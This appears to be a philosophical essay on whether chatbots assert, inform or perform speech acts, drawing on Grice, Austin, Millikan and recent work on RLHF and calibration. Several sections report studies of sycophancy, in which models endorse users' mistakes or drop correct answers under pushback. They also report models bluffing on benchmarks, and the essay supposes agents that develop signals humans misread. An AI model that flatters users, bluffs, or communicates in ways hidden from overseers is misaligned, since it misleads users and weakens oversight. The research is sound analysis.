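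A better test would apply Moore's idea about communication breakdowns in a setting rarely described in human text. Researchers could give an agent an unfamiliar code indicating whether another agent had missed its message or misunderstood it. If the agent sent the message again when it was missed and reworded it when it was misunderstood, they could alter its internal record of which failure had occurred and see whether its response changed accordingly. They could also adapt the infant experiment by having the booking agent misread the request but reserve the right seat by accident. An agent that only wanted the seat would have no reason to correct the misunderstanding, though one trained to correct every mistake might do so anyway.

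Agents that learn together may also develop signals that people misread. Suppose training rewards the two agents only when the traveller gets a seat. They might come to use "I'm checking availability" whenever the train is full, because the planning agent has learned to look for another train when it receives this message. Between the agents, the sentence would signal that there were no seats, but a person reading it would understand only its ordinary English meaning.

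### Whether people meet Grice's conditions

The philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah uses evidence about people to challenge several critics who deny that language models have linguistic competence on the grounds that the models lack communicative intentions. He argues that these critics rely on strongly Gricean assumptions about what linguistic competence involves, and that we now know these assumptions to be empirically untenable. He thinks that if we drop them and fairly compare the architecture of language models with that of human minds, we find no good reason to suppose that models lack communicative intentions.

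Children talk long before they can pass tests of deeply nested thought, which supports the first part of this argument if Grice's theory describes steps that speakers actually go through. One Gricean reply is Sperber's view that people have an innate capacity for handling nested thoughts with ease, in which case explicit tests might underestimate what children do automatically. Moore objects that this stipulates that evolution solved the problem but doesn't explain how. Another reply, which Bar-On notes, is that Grice may not have been describing psychological processes. An analysis of what it is to mean something could be correct even if speakers never think through its conditions, but then it would give us less reason to look for nested thoughts inside a chatbot.

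Attah's argument weakens the case against chatbots that relies on the upper steps of the ladder. If a three-year-old can tell her father something without thinking about his thoughts about her intentions, it would be unfair to require this of a machine. But the machine may still lack communicative intentions, because it may differ from the child in simpler ways. A toddler's one-word answer may be only a proto-assertion, an early or partial form of assertion. Yet when she says "up" and her father ignores her, she pulls at his sleeve because she still wants him to lift her. To put a chatbot on a par with her, we would need evidence that it also wants something from its audience, even in a thin sense, beyond the fact that it writes as people do when they want something.

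## What post-training adds to next-token prediction

Pre-training trains a model only to match what people wrote, so a model with no further training imitates how people write when they want something. Post-training adds other standards, such as whether raters like a reply or whether an answer is correct. If training selects outputs for matching the facts, those outputs may have the function of informing readers, whether or not the model intends to inform anyone.

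### From likely text to rewarded answers

Pre-training minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as:

L(p̂) = E_{x∼p}[−log p̂(x)]

Here x is a passage, p is the distribution the training passages come from, p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to the passage, and E is the average over passages. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each token adds its own penalty. Suppose that after "The last train leaves at 23:" a model assigns "40" a probability of 0.98 and "10" a probability of 0.015. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.02 if the next token is "40" and 4.2 if it is "10".

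The loss doesn't depend on when the train actually runs. If the passage is from a novel or an expired timetable, the model gets a lower loss by predicting the time in the text, even though it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that even pre-training on error-free text leads to errors about facts that follow no pattern and rarely appear. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

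Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a different objective. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the standard version, which is to choose the model π that maximises:

E_{y∼π(·|x)}[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_base(·|x))

- x is the prompt and y is a reply.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, and π_base(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to it.
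- r(x, y) is the reward, a number that scores the reply.
- E is the average over the replies that the model in training would produce.
- KL is a measure of how far the model has drifted from the starting model. It equals Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)], summed over all replies, and it is zero if the two models agree.
- β sets the pressure to score well. A larger β makes drifting cheaper.

The best possible solution multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^{βr(x, y)} and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the traveller writes, "The last train is at ten past midnight, isn't it?" The starting model agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time. If agreeing earns 1 point more than correcting, the trained model will agree 54% of the time with β = 1 and 90% with β = 3. If correcting earns 1 point more, it will agree 14% of the time with β = 1 and 2%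 with β = 3. Training makes the reply with the higher reward more likely, and which reply that is depends on where the reward comes from.

Usually a second model, the reward model, learns it from people's choices between pairs of replies. The most common method assumes that:

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))})

If raters choose the agreeable reply 73% of the time, the reward model should score it about 1 point higher, which is the gap in the example.

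Other training uses outcomes that a program can check. The reward might be 1 if the model's code passes a set of tests or a proof checker accepts its proof, and 0 otherwise. A rail company could similarly check each departure time the model gives against the timetable. Shapira and colleagues point out that a checker that rewards wrong answers is badly specified, whereas a reward model that favours agreeable errors may be accurately reproducing the raters' preferences.

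### How an output gets a function

Many philosophers think that selection can give a thing a function. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) illustrates this with frogs. If a certain kind of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, then carrying that information is its function in frogs today. The activity can go wrong, as when a frog snaps at a pellet. Vervets' signals about leopards may get their content in a similar way.

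Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can assert things only if its outputs have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that the outputs are meant to match the facts. They also require that others can sanction the system, a condition they think current models fail. On their view, a purely pre-trained model has no descriptive functions. As Williams and Bayne explain the point, the function of its outputs may be merely to be statistically probable. But a model tuned for correctness, or for groundedness (keeping to what its sources support), may have descriptive functions, because its training favoured outputs that matched the facts.

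This seems right about outputs, but the internal states of a pre-trained model may be different. Information about trains helps to predict text about trains, so pre-training could select an internal state because it carries that information. The state would then have the function of representing something about trains, though the sentence the model produces would only have the function of being likely.

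Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that later training makes this kind of difference. They hold that models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish", and that fine-tuning applies the same procedure to more specialised data, sometimes with people deciding which completion is correct. They conclude that if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the hidden token in a sequence.

The description of language models as next-token predictors fits supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example replies, but not reinforcement learning, where there is no hidden token to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, possibly one that nobody has ever written, and gets a score for it. It still produces the reply by giving probabilities to tokens, but its training selects for replies that score well. The mistake in the description doesn't show that the model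 intends to inform anyone, since a trained model need not pursue the score that shaped it.

### Functions from designers, deployers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that, because AI systems are artefacts, their functions may depend on what people want from them rather than on how they came about. On this proposal, a system has a "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only on next-token prediction.

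The parts of the system get their functions from what they contribute to this purpose, even if nobody knows what the parts do. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so according to the proposal, forming the plates was a function of the minerals. Likewise, a component of a neural network that no engineer has identified could have the function of carrying information about departure times.

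The proposal is mainly about what a model's internal states represent, but it also matters for outputs. It suggests that Butlin and Viebahn are too strict about pre-trained models, since a company could use one as an enquiry desk. It also fits the way people judge chatbots. The traveller will call "23:10" a mistake if the train leaves at 23:40, without first looking up how the developer trained the model.

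But a thing can acquire a deployment function very easily. Someone who reads tea leaves to forecast tomorrow's weather seems to give the leaves that function, though nothing about them depends on the weather. Functions could also conflict. The rail company may want the chatbot to give accurate times and to stop people from phoning, while a playwright uses it to write lines for a station announcer. A deployment function determines what we should count as an error. A function that comes from selection for correctness also helps to explain why errors are rare, so it is more informative about the model.

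Both views fit Williams and Bayne's observation that people use chatbots in many of the ways they do only because the outputs are informative often enough. This partly explains why chatbots continue to exist, so selection can go on after training, as companies keep the systems that customers find useful.

### Truth or the rater's approval

If developers reward whatever raters prefer, truth raises a reply's reward only to the extent that raters notice and value it. A model tuned purely for approval might be indifferent to truth, like a bullshitter in the philosophical sense. Researchers mostly study this problem as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

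Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour replies that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing replies got the higher average reward.

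They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. So these rewards pushed towards truth on most prompts, but towards sycophancy on a large minority.

Raters may prefer a supportive reply that they know is wrong, or they may try to reward truth but share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They propose subtracting just enough reward for endorsing a false belief to stop training from making such endorsements more common. In the example of the midnight train, subtracting 1 point would bring agreement back to 30%. Such endorsements are hard to detect reliably because users often imply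 their beliefs without stating them.

But preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. One test challenged the models' correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. Another asked for the models' views on a disputed question after the user had stated their own. A third measured how far the models' advice protected users' self-image, for instance by accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the average score over the three models, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

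| Test | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Echoing opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, were then trained further on checkable outcomes. OLMo 3's score for echoing opinions rose from 82% to 94% during this training, so rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to echo opinions when there is no correct answer to check.

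These results suggest that much sycophancy is learned imitation. A model can learn to agree from examples of agreeable replies, before anyone rewards it for pleasing a rater. Sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that a model wants approval. Yang and colleagues also point out that developers choose the examples, and so may be more responsible for the habit than raters are.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) think that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Every pre-trained model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. But giving in to "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" came with post-training. In most cases the pre-trained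 models gave up no more than 20% of their correct answers after this objection. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

This seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where pre-trained models gave in most often. But the rebuttals in that test included arguments and citations, whereas "Are you sure?" gives no reason to change an answer.

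When the user instead replied "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option, the post-trained models switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases. Several did so almost as readily when they had strongly favoured their own answer. If a chatbot withdraws well-supported answers whenever someone disagrees, it isn't responding to the evidence, even though it may seem to be retracting an unsupported claim, as a good asserter would, when it corrects itself on request.

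### Truthfulness and calibration

Post-training makes models more truthful in some respects. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces certain errors that models copy from their training data, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But it can also make models less well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80%. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning.

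Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller models. Post-training increased the lead of a model's top answer over its second choice by a factor of about two to twenty. Accuracy changed by only a few percentage points on three of the four question sets, and by up to 17 points on the fourth, TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The released models typically gave their top answer a probability of at least 0.89, well above their accuracy. A large lead makes a model less likely to accept corrections as well as bad suggestions, so a model that rarely changes its answer isn't necessarily more truthful.

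Part of the trouble is that rewards for right answers often ignore confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that training with such rewards can worsen calibration and lead to more wrong answers on other kinds of problem. They had models state a confidence with each answer and added a Brier score term to the reward. This term subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. The added term improved calibration, and the method as a whole also improved accuracy.

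### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages models to bluff, as it does students in an exam. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

This is better than the 0 points for "I don't know" however small p is, as long as it isn't zero. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The expected score is then:

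p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

This is above 0 only if p is more than 0.75.

| Chance that "23:40" is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula yields 3.) If a wrong answer would strand a traveller, a penalty of 9 and a threshold of 90% might be more suitable.

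The proposal concerns tests rather than training rewards, but developers choose data and methods partly by how well the resulting models score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the usual scoring favours a model that guesses over one that declines to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

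They also told four leading models of 2025 how each question would be scored. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Does the penalty teach a norm of assertion?

Some philosophers hold that a speaker may assert something only if they have good grounds for it, while others hold that the speaker must know it. The penalty resembles the first rule, since it makes answering without enough support a bad bet and lets the required support rise with the stakes.

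It fits the second kind less well. Suppose the traveller holds one of a million lottery tickets, and the draw has taken place but the result hasn't been announced. "Your ticket lost" is almost certain to be true and would pass any of the thresholds above. Yet many philosophers think that nobody should flatly assert it before learning the result, because they don't know it. The scoring also leaves out replies that people can give, such as "I think it's 23:40, but check the board". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a simplification.

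Conforming to a norm is also different from following it. Training with a fixed penalty could produce a model that declines to answer when it should without representing any rule about when to answer. Stating the penalty in the prompt is a better test, because the model then has to adjust its behaviour to a rule it has just read. The four models did this to some extent. But a person can follow the rules of a quiz without asserting anything to the quizmaster, who already knows the answers. So even perfect scores would show only that a model can regulate its answers in one of the ways that good asserters do.

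### Informing without intending to inform

Butlin and Viebahn, quoted by Williams and Bayne, imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its readings have the function of matching the temperature, and feedback from users keeps them accurate, but the thermometer doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. A chatbot tuned for correctness could be a far more sophisticated device of the same kind.

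Suppose the rail chatbot correctly writes "23:40", and the traveller replies, "Great, I'll have breakfast first." She seems to think the train leaves in the morning. A clerk who wanted her to know the departure time would correct her. The chatbot's answer was accurate, and a reward for true sentences gives no credit for clearing up her misunderstanding. The chatbot may still correct her, because it has learned from examples that people do.

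Rewarding approval doesn't necessarily give a model goals that involve the reader, even though her approval depends on what she thinks. The model can often please her by repeating an opinion she has typed, which doesn't require representing her mind. If it did acquire a goal about her beliefs in this way, the goal might be to agree with them rather than to make them true.

Developers could bring a model closer to intending to inform by rewarding it when its reader ends up with a true belief, which they could check by asking her, for example, when the train leaves. The model's messages would then have the function of informing her, not just of being true. Whether the model also had the goal of informing her would still depend on what training had produced inside it. A model with that goal should notice unfamiliar kinds of misunderstanding and find new ways to clear them up, even when nobody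 was going to check what the reader believed.

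## Convention or intention as the source of force

When a jury foreman says "Guilty" at the right moment in court, the court's procedure gives the word the force of a verdict, whatever he hopes to make anyone believe. If every speech act worked like this, a chatbot might perform them without communicative intentions, because an accepted procedure could make its words count as a statement or a booking. On the rival view, most utterances get their force from an intention that the speaker wants the audience to recognise, and a chatbot without such intentions would only imitate speech acts.

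### Austin's conditions for success

Austin listed six conditions for successfully performing acts such as marrying, betting and naming a ship:

1. There is an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, in which certain people say certain words in certain circumstances.
2. The people and circumstances are right for the procedure.
3. The participants carry it out correctly.
4. They carry it out completely.
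5. If the procedure is meant for people with certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, the participants have them.
6. The participants later act accordingly.

If one of the first four conditions fails, the act misfires and is void. A couple are not married if the ship's purser conducts the ceremony instead of the captain. If the fifth or sixth condition fails, the act still takes place, but Austin called it an abuse of the procedure. Someone who says "I promise" without intending to keep his word has nevertheless promised.

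Suppose a rail company's chatbot writes "Your seat is booked". The act misfires if the company never connected the chatbot to its booking system. If it did, a missing intention looks like an abuse at most, and the booking stands. But Austin added that people can do any action by accident, which may make an act void for a separate reason.

Searle developed the idea in his book *Speech Acts* (1969) by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Regulative rules, such as table manners, govern behaviour that could exist without them. Constitutive rules, such as the rules of chess, make a new kind of behaviour possible, and they typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Just as a certain position on the board counts as checkmate, an assertion counts as an undertaking that things are as the speaker says, and a promise counts as taking on an obligation. But Searle also gave intention a role, because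 he required the person promising to intend his words to put him under the obligation.

Millikan (2021), in *Proper Function and Convention in Speech Acts*, doubts that saying the right words automatically counts as anything. In her view, a conventional move starts a pattern that others may continue, though they usually won't if they think the person made the move by mistake. Laws and sanctions can override this, which is why people can hold a careless player or signatory to his move. She also points out that a convention can lead people to treat a speaker as if he had a certain intention, but can't give him one.

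### Strawson's range

Strawson thought that Austin's account fits verdicts and weddings but not all speech acts. If someone calls out to a skater, "The ice over there is very thin", he may be warning her without following any special procedure. The conventions of English determine what his words mean, and his intention to put her on her guard makes them a warning. "Don't go" can likewise be an entreaty because of the speaker's situation, manner and intention, even if he doesn't kneel or say "I entreat you".

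Strawson therefore placed speech acts on a range. Verdicts, marriages and an umpire's "Out!" are at the conventional end, and warnings and entreaties are at the other. Orders lie in between, because the speaker wants the hearer to recognise what he wants but also relies on social rules about who may give orders. The two ends differ in how an act can fail to have its intended result. A batsman who refuses to leave after the umpire gives him out breaks a rule of the procedure, whereas the skater who understands the warning and skates on does not.

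The intentionalist account handles improvised communication well. The philosopher Daniel Harris, who defends it, notes that the right wiggle of one's nose can be enough to communicate. A host who mentions the last train to a lingering guest succeeds in hinting if she realises that he wants her to leave. But Strawson excluded insinuation, because a person who insinuates something wants the audience to suspect his intention without being sure of it.

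The account fits highly conventional acts less well. A bridge player who lets slip the word "redouble" may have redoubled, whatever he meant, if the others are playing strictly. A man can leave someone a legacy in a will that nobody ever reads. Strawson considered the slip at bridge a deviant case, and remarked that only cheats would ask a player who kept making it to play again.

Millikan thinks many speech acts fall between the conventional and intentional ends. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", it is adjourned in one sense, but if everyone carries on passing motions, the chair's intention has failed. She also places informing closer to the conventional end than Strawson did. On her theory, declarative sentences survive because hearers often believe them, so a hearer who believes what she is told completes a conventional pattern. On this view, using a declarative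 sentence is enough to count as telling someone something, in a broad sense, even if the speaker has some other aim.

### Lepore and Stone's defence of convention

Lepore and Stone (2016), in *Précis of Imagination and Convention*, argue that linguistic rules explain much of what philosophers usually attribute to guesses about the speaker's intentions. A diner who says "Can I have the French toast please?" is normally ordering breakfast. A follower of Grice might say that the waiter works this out by asking why anyone would want to know whether they can have the toast. Lepore and Stone think the sentence has two meanings in English, one that only raises the question and another that also expresses a preference for having the toast if the answer is yes.

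Lepore and Stone describe conversation as a series of changes to a "scoreboard", David Lewis's term for the state of play. Stainton and Viger (2018) explain in *Two Questions about Interpretive Effects* that, on this view, whether an utterance is a statement, a question or a request is part of the change it makes. This seems promising for chatbots, since a sentence could change the score whatever produced it. But Harris notes that Lepore and Stone still let the speaker's intentions choose between meanings that the grammar leaves open. If a chatbot writes "Can I have your booking number?", something has to make this a request and not just a question. Perhaps the earlier conversation can, just as Lepore and Stone propose that it settles what pronouns refer to.

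In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue that conventions give chatbots' sentences their ordinary meaning without any intention. They set aside whether chatbots perform speech acts, but one of their examples bears on the question. A doctor accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. The nurse carries out a test and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

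A conventionalist could conclude that the doctor gave an instruction by accident. But the nurse would be equally blameless if she merely had good reason to think she had received one. If the doctor had written a minute later, "Sorry, that wasn't for you", the nurse would probably have concluded that the doctor had never told her to do anything. The example is better evidence that the words had a public meaning than that they had the force of an instruction.

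### Four outputs

The two accounts give different results for different machine outputs. In the table, the traffic fine comes from a camera system that reads number plates and prints notices, and the ironic aside is a chatbot's reply to a traveller whose train has been cancelled for the third time.

| Output | If convention gives it force | If intention gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| "The last train leaves at 23:40." | A statement, if a declarative answer to a question is enough | A statement only if the system intends the traveller to recognise that it is informing her |
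| "Your seat is booked." | A booking, if the company has given the system this power | A booking only through the intentions of people at the company, unless the system has its own |
| "You are fined £60." | A fine, if the notice meets the law's conditions | A fine only through the intentions of the officials who set up the system |
| "Another triumph for the timetable." | A criticism only if irony is itself a conventional device | A criticism only if the system intends her to see that it isn't praising the timetable |

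Strawson placed speech acts on a range from those that depend on convention to those that depend on the speaker's intention. The booking and the fine fall near the conventional end, so they can take effect even if the machine has no intention. But Strawson thought that a conventional form made up for a missing intention only in unusual cases, and with automated fines it does so every time, since no official considers the individual driver. He also suggested that a speaker may be only the mouthpiece of another agency with general intentions. An official's general intention to fine speeding drivers could supply the missing intention, though this leaves open whose speech act the notice is.

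The booking confirmation seems both to reserve a seat and to tell the traveller that she has one. The reservation can be valid by convention even if the system tells her nothing in Grice's sense. Whether it also creates a contract is a separate legal question. The answer about the last train is only an act of telling, so the choice between convention and intention matters more for it than for the booking.

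Irony is the hardest case for a strict conventionalist. The ordinary meaning of "Another triumph for the timetable" is praise, and no accepted procedure turns it into a criticism. Millikan suggests that sarcasm may be a conventional device that overrides the normal function of the words, in which case a chatbot could perhaps use it as it uses other conventions. Lepore and Stone would say that an ironic remark, even one made by a person, invites the audience to think imaginatively and doesn't communicate a definite content.

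Harris reports their argument for the same view of metaphor. Vincent van Gogh said that conscience is man's compass. He might have meant that we should follow our consciences, or that we will get lost if we don't, and since neither paraphrase is clearly better, he couldn't reasonably have expected us to pick one. Harris replies that people can still misunderstand the remark, for instance by thinking that consciences work by magnetism. This is a good reply, and it applies to irony too. If a person had made the chatbot's remark, a traveller who took it as praise for the timetable would have misunderstood it.

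### The right words without the act

Conventionalism risks counting too many things as speech acts. An actor playing a priest can pronounce a couple married, a parrot can say "I promise", and an engineer can test the loudspeakers in an empty station by playing an announcement that the next train is cancelled. The words are right in each case, but nobody marries the couple, makes a promise or asserts that the train is cancelled.

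Austin excluded speech on stage, in poems and in soliloquies because he thought it depended on the normal use of language. In other cases, he could say that the speaker lacks the necessary authority. He imagined smashing the bottle against a new ship and naming it the *Mr. Stalin* without having been chosen to name it, and the ship would not get that name. Millikan argues that people copy a pattern from one wedding to the next that includes the context and the speaker's position as well as the words, so an actor in a stage wedding copies the words but not the rest of the pattern.

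The conventionalist view explains the recording well. The recording announces a cancellation when the station's control system plays it to waiting passengers, but not when the engineer plays it at night. It has no intentions on either occasion, and the difference comes from how the railway uses it. An intentionalist could also explain the difference by what the staff intend.

Setting and authority explain much less about assertions and warnings, which people can make almost anywhere without holding any position. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an actor whose part requires him to shout "Fire!" and insist that he means it. A real fire breaks out, and he shouts the same words from the same stage, but now he is trying to warn the audience. That intention explains the difference, even if the audience ignores the warning. No phrase could reliably mark a real warning, because a playwright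 could put that phrase in the script too.

### Whether a chatbot's setting qualifies

A rail company that puts a chatbot on its enquiries page and invites passengers to ask about trains gives it much the same role as an enquiry clerk. This makes the chatbot better placed than a parrot to perform speech acts by convention. But Austin's first condition also requires people to accept the procedure, and it is unclear how far they do. Stone and Stojnić describe how the journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days, and enrolled them in one of the camps it suggested. Klein evidently relied on the output, but this doesn't show that he took GPT-5 to have told him anything, since people also rely on thermometers without thinking that a thermometer has told them anything.

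The company's authorisation probably covers train times but not advice about chest pain. A notice telling passengers to check all times on the departure board weakens that authorisation, though a clerk could add the same warning and still be making a statement. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable setting. It displays facts, fiction and homework in the same window, and only the conversation shows which the user has asked for.

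Millikan's theory suggests instead that an act's force depends on which earlier acts it copies. A raised hand, for example, may copy earlier votes or earlier requests to speak. A parrot copies the sound of "I promise" but not the occasions on which people promise. A chatbot learns from many examples of questions and answers, so its reply about the train copies both the words and the occasions on which people use them. When it writes dialogue for a play, it follows examples of scripted dialogue instead.

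This seems to be the best conventionalist case for treating the reply as a statement, because it distinguishes the chatbot from the parrot without relying on the chatbot's intentions. But it sets a low standard. Millikan allows that someone who says "Open the door" in a skit may really be asking, though not seriously. Philosophers who, like Butlin and Viebahn, think assertion has its own norms will also require more than a copied pattern.

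### Leighton's framework-relative answer

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) tries to make progress without choosing between the rival theories. He borrows the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between two kinds of representation. In i-representation, a sentence represents something through its role in reasoning. For example, "The last train leaves at 23:40" implies that there is no train at 23:50. In e-representation, something represents its environment by tracking it, as a fuel gauge tracks the amount of fuel in a tank.

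Leighton divides the second kind further. A fuel gauge moves by itself when the tank empties, but someone has to revise a map of Pittsburgh when the city builds a new street. On his minimal account, symbols like maps and sentences represent the world if people are entitled to treat them as being about it. This requires a practice in which people can challenge a claim, observations can count against it, and participants withdraw it when it proves wrong.

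Leighton concludes that chatbots' outputs clearly have the first kind of representation. In his example, a chatbot lists the attractions of Paris, the user clarifies that they meant Paris, Texas, and the chatbot then describes the town's replica Eiffel Tower, which has a cowboy hat. Whether the outputs also represent the world depends on the framework. A Gricean requires communicative intentions, while other theorists require causal links to the things described or a suitable function. A pragmatist may require only the practice of challenge and correction. Leighton thinks the pragmatist's conditions are enough to explain how chatbots help people coordinate.

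This helps explain why people who agree about everything a chatbot does can still disagree about whether it speaks, but it doesn't settle what force its outputs have. "The last train leaves at 23:40" has the same implications whether someone asserts it, guesses it or reads it from a script, so we can't tell from its role in reasoning which of these the person is doing. People also draw inferences from a printed timetable, challenge it and correct it, but the timetable doesn't perform speech acts.

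Leighton also starts from the claim that language models have no intentions, which he treats as widely agreed although it is one of the main points in dispute. Experiments on planning give some reason to credit models with goals in a thin sense. Leighton argues that models are sensitive to norms but can't take responsibility for following them, partly because a model corrected in one conversation may repeat its mistake in the next. A person with severe amnesia might do the same and still make assertions. He says that better training won't remove this limitation in models, but he restricts his claim to current kinds of system, so it is unclear what would count as removing it.

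His advice to choose a framework that suits one's purpose works for a traveller who only needs to catch the train. It is less useful if she wants to know whether anyone told her when the train leaves, because the frameworks disagree about that.

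## Assertion, commitment and the possibility of sanctions

Whether anyone told the traveller when the last train leaves depends on what it takes to assert something, and philosophers disagree about that. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main accounts. One identifies assertions by their grammar, and a chatbot easily satisfies it by writing declarative sentences. The other accounts require more. Some philosophers hold that to assert something is to express a belief. Robert Stalnaker described assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground, which is what the people in a conversation jointly take for granted. Timothy Williamson held that assertion is the speech act whose defining rule is to say only what one knows. Robert Brandom holds that an asserter takes on a commitment, as does Marsili, more recently, in *The definition of assertion*. Others think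 that assertions have the function of giving hearers true beliefs.

| Account | What it requires | Does a current chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing belief | A capacity to believe or disbelieve what one says | Partly, if its internal states are close enough to beliefs |
| Updating the common ground (Stalnaker) | An attempt to get hearers to take something for granted | Its later replies build on earlier ones, but it may not be attempting anything |
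| Knowledge norm (Williamson) | Being subject to the rule "say only what you know" | Unclear, because philosophers disagree about what makes the rule apply |
| Commitment (Brandom, Marsili) | Being open to criticism for falsehoods and having to answer challenges | It usually answers challenges, but critics deny that it has any duty to |
| Informing | Outputs whose function is to give hearers true beliefs | Probably, if post-training selected for correctness |

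Once the rail chatbot has given the time, its later replies usually take it for granted, for instance when the traveller asks how long she has left, so the common-ground account seems to suit chatbots. But the account treats an assertion as a proposal, which a speaker makes on purpose, and this raises the question of intentions again. Schiller's *Directing Thought* develops a version that relies less on belief. On this version, people maintain the common ground by accepting things for practical purposes, and an asserter signals that others can rely on him to act as though what he says is true. An agent that orders the traveller a taxi for 23:15 acts as though her train leaves at 23:40. A chatbot that only writes text has fewer ways to do this.

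Williamson compared assertion to a game. Nobody can castle unless the rules of chess are in force, and on his view nobody can assert anything unless the rule about knowledge applies to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* discusses what could put such a rule in force. One possibility is that speakers collectively accept it, though philosophers disagree about whether an asserter needs knowledge, justified belief or something else, and chess players rarely disagree about the rules of chess. Another possibility is that the rule applies to every assertion, whatever speakers think, but then it doesn't help us find out whether the chatbot's sentence is an assertion.

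*The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. The paper treats the sentence as an assertion that claims knowledge, and concludes that models trained on human feedback systematically assert things without access to any justification. If the norms of assertion don't apply to models, however, models can't violate them, just as a toddler who pushes a pawn sideways hasn't cheated at chess.

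Models do seem to have learned a rule for human speakers. Zheng and colleagues compared each model's predictions of what Robin would say with the behaviour of imaginary speakers who followed different rules. One said anything true, one asserted only what her evidence justified, and one asserted only what she believed. The predictions of three of the four model families fitted the belief rule best. Those of the fourth, K2, fitted the belief and justification rules equally well when it reasoned first. The researchers didn't test Williamson's rule, and their results don't address whether any rule binds the models themselves.

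### What a commitment involves

Marsili divides an asserter's commitment into accountability and discursive responsibility. Accountability means that others may criticise the asserter if his claim is false. Discursive responsibility means that if someone properly challenges the claim, he must show that it is true or take it back.

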